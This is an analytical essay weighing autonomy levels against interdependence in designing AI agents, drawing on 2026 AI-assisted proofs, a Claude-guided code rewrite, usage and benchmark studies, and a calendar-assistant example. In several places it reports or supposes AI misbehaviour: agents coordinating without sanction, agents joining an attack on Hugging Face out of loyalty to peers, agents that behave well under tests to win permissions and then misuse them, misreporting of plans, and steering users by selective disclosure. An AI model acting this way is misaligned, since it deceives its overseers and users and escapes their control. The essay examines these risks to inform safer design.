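### Two proofs and a rewrite

People played very different roles in two successes in mathematics. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI set its agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem, each of which carries a $1 million prize. About 88 hours later, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had solved one of them by showing that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce speeds that grow without limit in a finite time.

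OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the researchers chose the problems and gave different versions of the question to separate groups of agents. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, the researchers moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes. They also used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them on.

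They could do all this without following the agents' work in detail. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages on the problem, more than eight a second, which is far too many for anyone to read. In a separate evaluation in 2026, agents coordinated in ways their developers hadn't sanctioned, which shows that interdependence among agents doesn't make them observable to people.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as both autonomous and directed by the mathematicians. Both can be true because people chose which problem to work on and the agents worked out the argument.

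Other mathematicians may have contributed indirectly. OpenAI began the project after hearing a rumour that two of the prize problems had been solved. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had adopted the method he was using with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release.

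Alpöge worked much more closely with an AI on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He guided Claude for months, and they proved it in November 2026. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", so an autonomy level that suited the start of the project would probably have been wrong by the end.

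Many other results needed much less guidance. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a comparison between Alpöge's work and 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. OpenAI's agents had also tried the Riemann hypothesis in September without announcing a proof. This is at most weak evidence that Alpöge's guidance was essential, because OpenAI used a different model and soon moved agents to Navier–Stokes.

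People could trust both proofs without understanding them, because the agents also wrote them in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Riemann proof is about 17 million lines long. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that four separate machine checks found no errors. Rubinstein's readable guide to the proof is 265 pages long and still depends on 13 statements that it doesn't prove. The Lean check is enough for someone who wants to know whether the hypothesis is true, but a mathematician who wants to use the ideas elsewhere still needs a proof that people can follow.

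Few jobs have such a reliable check, but some software projects come close. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, about 535,000 lines of code, to another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, too many for one person to read carefully. But the engineer could compare the new program's behavior with the old one's, which would not have been possible with an entirely new program.

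Sumner, who is not a mathematician, also tried mathematics. Anthropic recounts that he mostly sent encouragement while about 60 agents improved a known result related to the Riemann hypothesis. Claude recommended that a human number theorist check the findings, and Alpöge and a colleague examined them. Because Sumner couldn't judge the mathematics himself, the project still needed specialists, though later and for less of the work.

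### What is missing without a comparison group

These successes don't show how much the people mattered. To find out, researchers would need to give the same agents the same problems without Alpöge's guidance, or without anyone passing ideas between groups. They would also need to count the attempts in which a mathematician guided an agent without success, since those are unlikely to be reported.

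Usage records have a similar problem, because people choose how closely to supervise an agent. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety system had flagged and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode may well be safer, as the experiment with the testers also suggests. But people might switch to manual approval because a job is dangerous, such as changing a company's live database, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. Anthropic also reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, but those customers may have been more productive to begin with.

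A company could get better evidence by randomly assigning new users to one of three default settings. The first group would approve every command, the second would approve only the plan, and the third would approve nothing but could redirect the agent at any time. Within each group, some users would see a running summary of the agent's work and others would not, to separate the effect of requiring approval from the effect of seeing what the agent does. The company could then plant harmless errors, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, and compare how many each group caught and how much good work it finished.

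## The argument for guiding frontier agents by interdependence, and the objections

Developers can't wait for such experiments before designing agents, so for now the choice between autonomy levels and interdependence rests partly on argument. Defenders of interdependence rely on four premises, though different papers emphasise different ones:

1. Important work by agents will remain joint work with people.
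2. The results and safety of that work depend on how people and agents manage their interdependence.
3. An autonomy level doesn't specify how they should manage it.
4. Developers can make agents observable, predictable and directable, and can test whether they have succeeded.

If all four are true, a developer who designs only by levels neglects something important. Levels could still be useful for other purposes, such as setting permissions.

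### Whether the work will remain joint

Johnson and Vera use a robot vacuum cleaner to illustrate the claim that work remains joint. The original Roomba bumped around a room at random. A later model built a map, which helped it clean more efficiently and let its owner see where it had cleaned, learn how long the job would take and schedule the next cleaning. The more capable machine gave its owner more ways to interact with it, but the owner still didn't help with the cleaning. Almost all work will probably remain joint in this limited sense, because someone has to say what they want and deal with the result. It is much less certain that people will keep doing part of the work.

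Self-driving cars show the difference. In 2019, Johnson and Vera pointed out that Tesla, which designed for an involved driver, had been selling cars for years, while Waymo, which treated people as passengers, had no commercial product. Waymo has since begun selling rides in driverless cars. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026), Kulveit, Leech and colleagues reply that even a driverless car belongs to a larger system, in which people drive the other cars and monitor the fleet.

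Other defenders make more limited claims. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, argue only that full autonomy is premature, because agents make things up, misread vague instructions and can't be held legally accountable. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is partly about what *should* happen. They want AI to complement people because AI that replaces them could increase inequality and leave people with less power. This is a reason to aim for joint work, but it doesn't provide evidence that joint work will last.

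### Why a level isn't enough

The best example of the second and third premises comes from NASA. In 2002, its Ames Research Center introduced an AI planner for the Mars rovers. Engineers entered 500 to 700 activities and about as many constraints, pressed "Plan All" and got a plan that fitted in as much science as possible. But the planner rearranged everything, which made its plans hard to check or change, and the engineers called it "the blender". They asked for a way to pin activities in place. Specialists who watched them work thought this wouldn't be enough, and had the algorithm changed to move the engineers' activities as little as possible while still improving the plan. According to Johnson and Vera, the engineers could then plan much faster than anyone had expected.

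In every version, the software proposed a plan and people decided whether to use it, so autonomy levels would hardly distinguish the versions. Johnson and Vera classify these levels as "team structure options", which leave out what the partners know about each other and how they coordinate. Their account is persuasive about the design problem, but it gives no planning times. It also comes partly from Vera, who led the development of mission software at NASA.

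Some experiments support this argument. Kulveit and colleagues cite work by Bansal and colleagues showing that the most accurate AI isn't always the best teammate, because people may struggle to predict it. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Daronnat and colleagues in which people coped better with systematic errors than with random ones.

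Zhu and colleagues also defend the fourth premise against the complaint that design principles are too vague to guide engineers. They suggest testing "shared control" by checking whether users can inspect, interrupt, override or redirect an agent. This is testable, but the test has to include people using these controls in time.

### What developers would do differently

Developers could give agents partners to work with during training, as well as tasks. Because real people are slow and expensive, researchers often have a language model play the user. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes one project in which researchers rewrote precise requests as vague ones, so that the agent learned to ask clarifying questions only when necessary.

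The choice of simulated user can affect how useful people find the trained assistant. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant with different simulated users and tested them with 283 people. Training with a model that only played a user made no clear difference, as people preferred the trained assistant to the original 51% of the time. When the researchers first trained the simulated user on messages from real people, the figure rose to 58%. On a separate benchmark, the simulator trained on real messages helped most with open-ended work such as creative writing, and made no significant difference in maths or coding. The assistants only chatted, so it is unclear how much of the gain would carry over to agents that use tools.

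Making simulated users more difficult doesn't always help either. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) varied how much of the simulated user's reply reached the agent during training. For users who convey little, none of the schedules it tried worked better than training with simulated users who convey more.

An easier option is to give the agent instructions. *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams* (Yurrita, Dell'Anna et al., 2026) offers 24 guidelines. Some are for the agent itself, such as telling teammates about its abilities and limits. A developer can train the agent to follow these or put them in the system prompt, the agent's standing instructions. Ten experts thought the guidelines could prevent problems, but nobody has yet shown that teams using them do better work.

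Kulveit and colleagues would benchmark AI working alone for quick screening, with simulated people while improving a design, and with real people only when a system is close to release. They propose starting with real software problems and four conditions: a person alone, an AI alone, both working at the same time, and both working at different times. The last two would help show how a pair's way of working together affects the result. They would also test people's unaided skills before and after, to see whether people had learned anything from working with the AI.

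Such tests take more resources than ordinary benchmarks. To reduce this burden, Khosravi and Huo propose repeating only some tasks with the person or the agent alone. Their method repeats more tasks where the missing result is hard to predict, and fewer where repetition takes more resources, such as a senior engineer's time.

Developers can already use a benchmark of teamwork, though it doesn't include human partners. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 240 tasks based on sources such as accident reports, clinical cases and negotiations. Each model first attempted a task alone with all the facts, and only the tasks it solved counted towards its score. The model then joined a team in which a scripted teammate caused trouble, for instance by withholding a fact or pushing for an unsafe shortcut. Scores were 20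 to 47 points lower than in teams where that teammate behaved well.

General ability predicted much of a model's score, but models of nearly equal ability differed by up to 11 points. The five leading models nearly always stood up to unsafe pressure and reported misconduct, with pass rates of 93% or higher. When an upset teammate withdrew while holding a key fact, they passed only 45% of the time. Their scores were lowest for handling conflict, though this partly reflects a scoring rule that penalises giving in even when the resulting agreement preserves most of the value for both sides. The benchmark is good evidence about how an agent treats its teammates, but it doesn't show whether a person can follow, predict or redirect the agent.

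**Release reports.** Wu et al. and Kulveit et al. both want developers to publish results on teamwork alongside the usual benchmarks. To cover the three requirements, a developer could also report what share of the agent's mistakes people catch, what share of its choices they predict, and what share of their corrections it carries out properly.

Companies already do parts of this. Google and OpenAI have published evidence on how well a monitor can rely on a model's written reasoning. According to Kulveit and colleagues, Anthropic's Economic Index classifies 52% of the tasks it covers as augmenting people, up from 47% in 2025, though that share doesn't measure how well people and the AI worked together. Fortune (2026) reports that Mira Murati's company, Thinking Machines, is trying to build "interaction models" that let people collaborate with AI more naturally.

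Developers could also start with an expert review, which needs no participants. Zhu and colleagues had three evaluators spend about an hour and a half with each of nine products and rate them on 14 principles from −2 to +2. ChatGPT averaged 1.14, Claude Code 0.43 and the companion app Character.ai −0.36. The products did especially badly at preventing unhealthy dependence, where they averaged −1.22. The ratings come from only three people, so they are better for finding problems than for ranking products.

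### Too few people, with too little to add

One person can't follow thousands of agents, and a company that runs them won't want to hire thousands of supervisors. But designing for interdependence doesn't require a person for each agent. A designer could have people choose the goals and check the combined results, while software checks individual steps. Levels that rely on human approval work less well with large numbers of agents. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan et al., 2026) points out that repeated requests burden people, and that passing a decision to someone doesn't help if they lack the time, context or expertise to make it.

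Agents can do some of the checking. *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* (2026) pairs a "Creator" agent, which proposes mathematical models of how materials behave, with an "Inspector" that tests them. Inspection is mandatory because, even with Claude Opus 4.7, about one in ten unchecked proposals was physically invalid. But Wu and colleagues found that models that resisted a single difficult teammate gave more unsafe approvals under collective pressure in larger teams. A company that replaces human supervisors with agents therefore needs to test the whole group, not just each agent.

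A more fundamental objection is that people may have nothing to add once the agent is better than they are. Johnson and Vera cited "centaur" chess, in which a person and a computer together could beat either alone. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner rarely improves their play. Zou and colleagues accept that the best amount of human involvement will fall as AI improves. They describe the value of a system as

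$$U = V \cdot S - C_h - C_e$$

Here *V* is the value of a success, *S* the success rate, *C<sub>h</sub>* the cost of people's involvement and *C<sub>e</sub>* the cost of errors.

Suppose an agent settles disputed invoices, and each success is worth £100. Alone, it succeeds 80% of the time, and its errors cost an average of £30 per invoice, so *U* is £50. Adding a reviewer who charges £15 per invoice raises the success rate to 90% and cuts the cost of errors to £10, so *U* rises to £65. A year later, a better agent succeeds 97% of the time alone, and its errors cost £4, so *U* is £93. The reviewer would raise the success rate to 98% and cut the cost of errors to £2, but *U* would fall to £81 because the review still costs £15.

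However, the reviewer's cost isn't fixed. If a clearer display cuts it to £2, *U* with a reviewer becomes £94, slightly more than without one. So how long people remain worth involving depends partly on how well the designer supports them. This reply works only while the person improves the result at all. For a job like chess, the interdependence view supports little more than letting people choose the game and see the moves.

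Coordination also takes time. Zou and colleagues concede this for urgent work, but argue that a short delay is worthwhile on many complex tasks if it makes success more likely. The agent could do most of the work alone and ask for help only at critical points. Mirsky and colleagues recommend borrowing decision rules from older research on agents, which weigh a better decision against the delay and the interruption. In a simple version, the agent asks whenever

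$$q \cdot L > c$$

where *q* is the chance that the answer prevents a mistake, *L* is what the mistake would cost and *c* is the cost of asking. If a question costs £2 of someone's time and has a one in 50 chance of preventing a £500 mistake, it is worth £10, so the agent should ask. But someone has to estimate *q*. If the agent does so and is overconfident, it will stay silent just when a question would help most.

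### Partners that deceive or persuade

The theory of joint activity assumes a partner that keeps its commitments. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) argues that agents built on language models usually have no explicit commitments. Older agent programs stored their goals in a form that a designer could inspect. With a language model, people have to infer the goal from its behavior, which can change. An agent might book a flight home that leaves after one conference ends, then book one that leaves on the last morning of the next conference because the ticket was on sale. The paper suggests building a conventional agent program that uses the language model for parts of the job and checks the results, which could make the agent more predictable.

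Designing for interdependence would help less with a misaligned agent, meaning one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Such an agent could misreport its plans and behave well whenever it detected a test. One reply is that levels of autonomy have the same problem, since a person who approves a false description provides little protection. A better reply is that records the agent can't alter and limits enforced by separate software don't depend on its honesty. But these are security measures, and the theory of joint activity offers little guidance on making them withstand a capable opponent, which seriously limits what interdependence can do for safety.

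A cooperative agent may cooperate with the wrong partner. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Wu and colleagues quote METR's finding that the agents joined partly because of "a general inclination to help their 'peers'". Training agents to be better teammates could strengthen this inclination unless it also teaches them when to refuse.

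Directability creates a different risk because people and agents can each influence the other. An agent that can warn people or make suggestions can also steer them. Mirsky and colleagues point out that it could do this without saying anything false, by choosing which facts to disclose. An assistant steering its user toward a certain flight could mention the low price and leave out the six-hour stopover.

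Removing the agent's influence would also remove useful warnings, and an agent that only asks for approval can still steer people by choosing what to show them. A designer can limit this risk by letting people see the options the agent rejected and question its assumptions. Mirsky and colleagues would judge trust by whether people delegate, check and intervene at the right times, not by whether they approve of the agent. A developer could present the same choice with different true facts and measure how far people's decisions shift. These measures would help with crude steering, but they may miss an agent that adapts its arguments to one person over months.

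### Law and competition

A law needs rules that officials can apply consistently, which favours simple approval thresholds. Defenders of interdependence can reply that some parts of the three requirements can also be written as thresholds. A regulator could require an agent to stop within five seconds of a command, or typical users to catch a certain share of planted errors. The second rule would need an agreed test and a definition of a typical user, so it would take longer to write and could still be a poor guide for unusual users.

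Regulators could also measure other properties of an agent. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes three: how rigid an agent's preferences are, how far it operates without people, and how persistently it pursues a goal. The second is close to what autonomy levels describe. The other two are more relevant to whether a person can change the agent's course, since an agent that works around every obstacle might treat a correction the same way. But the law would still need rules about permission, because a person who understands a payment may still have no right to make it.

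Competition is probably the hardest objection to answer with better design. Zou and colleagues list lower labour costs, greater speed, easy expansion and round-the-clock work as the attractions of full autonomy. A company that removes its reviewers gets these benefits immediately, while other people may bear some of the harm from its mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues hope new benchmarks will change what developers compete over. This might work where customers notice the difference. Zhu and colleagues cite a finding that project maintainers would reject about half of the agent-written code changes that pass a standard benchmark, which gives customers a reason to want agents that are easier to work with. But reviewers would still cost money, and where the harm falls on others, companies would probably need a legal duty or the threat of damages to keep them.

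### Permissions that depend on the three requirements

A compromise is to let levels set an agent's permissions, but grant those permissions only if the agent meets the three requirements. Before an agent could do a kind of work without approval, its developer would have to show that people can follow, predict and redirect it in that work. Regulators would still have a simple label, but it would carry more information than it does now. In research on teamwork, O'Neill and colleagues (cited by Yurrita and colleagues) already use levels as a threshold, counting a machine as a team member only if it reaches at least level 5 or 6 on an autonomy scale.

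A personal assistant shows how the compromise could work. Mirsky and colleagues describe an agent with access to someone's email and calendar, which has to organise a busy week. They note that moving a routine appointment without asking may be fine, while cancelling an important meeting may not be. Suppose the user is Nadia, an architect, and the assistant must at first ask before doing any of the following:

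| Action | When it may act without asking |
|---|---|
| Move a routine meeting | Once Nadia can see each move, predict which meetings it will move, and undo a move before anyone else hears about it |
| Cancel a client meeting | Never, because an apology may not repair the damage |
| Tell others why she is busy | Only for work reasons, in words she has approved |

During the first week, the assistant consults Nadia on 20 moves. She first guesses which meeting it will choose each time, and is right 12 times. Most of her wrong guesses involve a weekly lunch with her sister, which the assistant treats as routine because it repeats. She tells it that family events aren't routine, and guesses 19 of the next 20 moves correctly. She also reverses three moves to test whether she can. Once, the assistant restores the meeting but not the room booking, so the developer has to fix that before the assistant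 gets more freedom.

After the fix, the assistant may move routine meetings without asking. It waits an hour before notifying other people, so that Nadia can change her mind. The calendar software blocks it from changing client meetings, whatever the assistant concludes about their importance.

With levels alone, Nadia would have had to choose between approving every move and approving none, without learning how the assistant defined "routine". If the assistant had met only the three requirements, she might have seen clearly that it had cancelled a client meeting, but too late to prevent it. The compromise avoids both problems but requires a lot of testing. If Nadia could predict only 80% of the assistant's choices, she would still get at least 19 out of 20 right about 7% of the time, and few people would put up with even a 20-choice test for a calendar assistant.

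The developer could instead run larger tests with paid participants before release, then track how often each customer reverses a move. A low rate alone wouldn't justify more freedom, because someone who never looks at the calendar won't reverse anything. The developer would also need to repeat the tests after replacing the underlying model, since Nadia's experience with the old one might no longer help her predict the new one.

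Rewarding good results with freedom creates another problem. Mirsky and colleagues note that an agent can model how its behaviour affects what people later delegate to it. It could therefore behave well during the tests to gain permissions and then misuse them. Random checks after the tests would make this harder, but the block on client meetings should stay in place however well the assistant performs.
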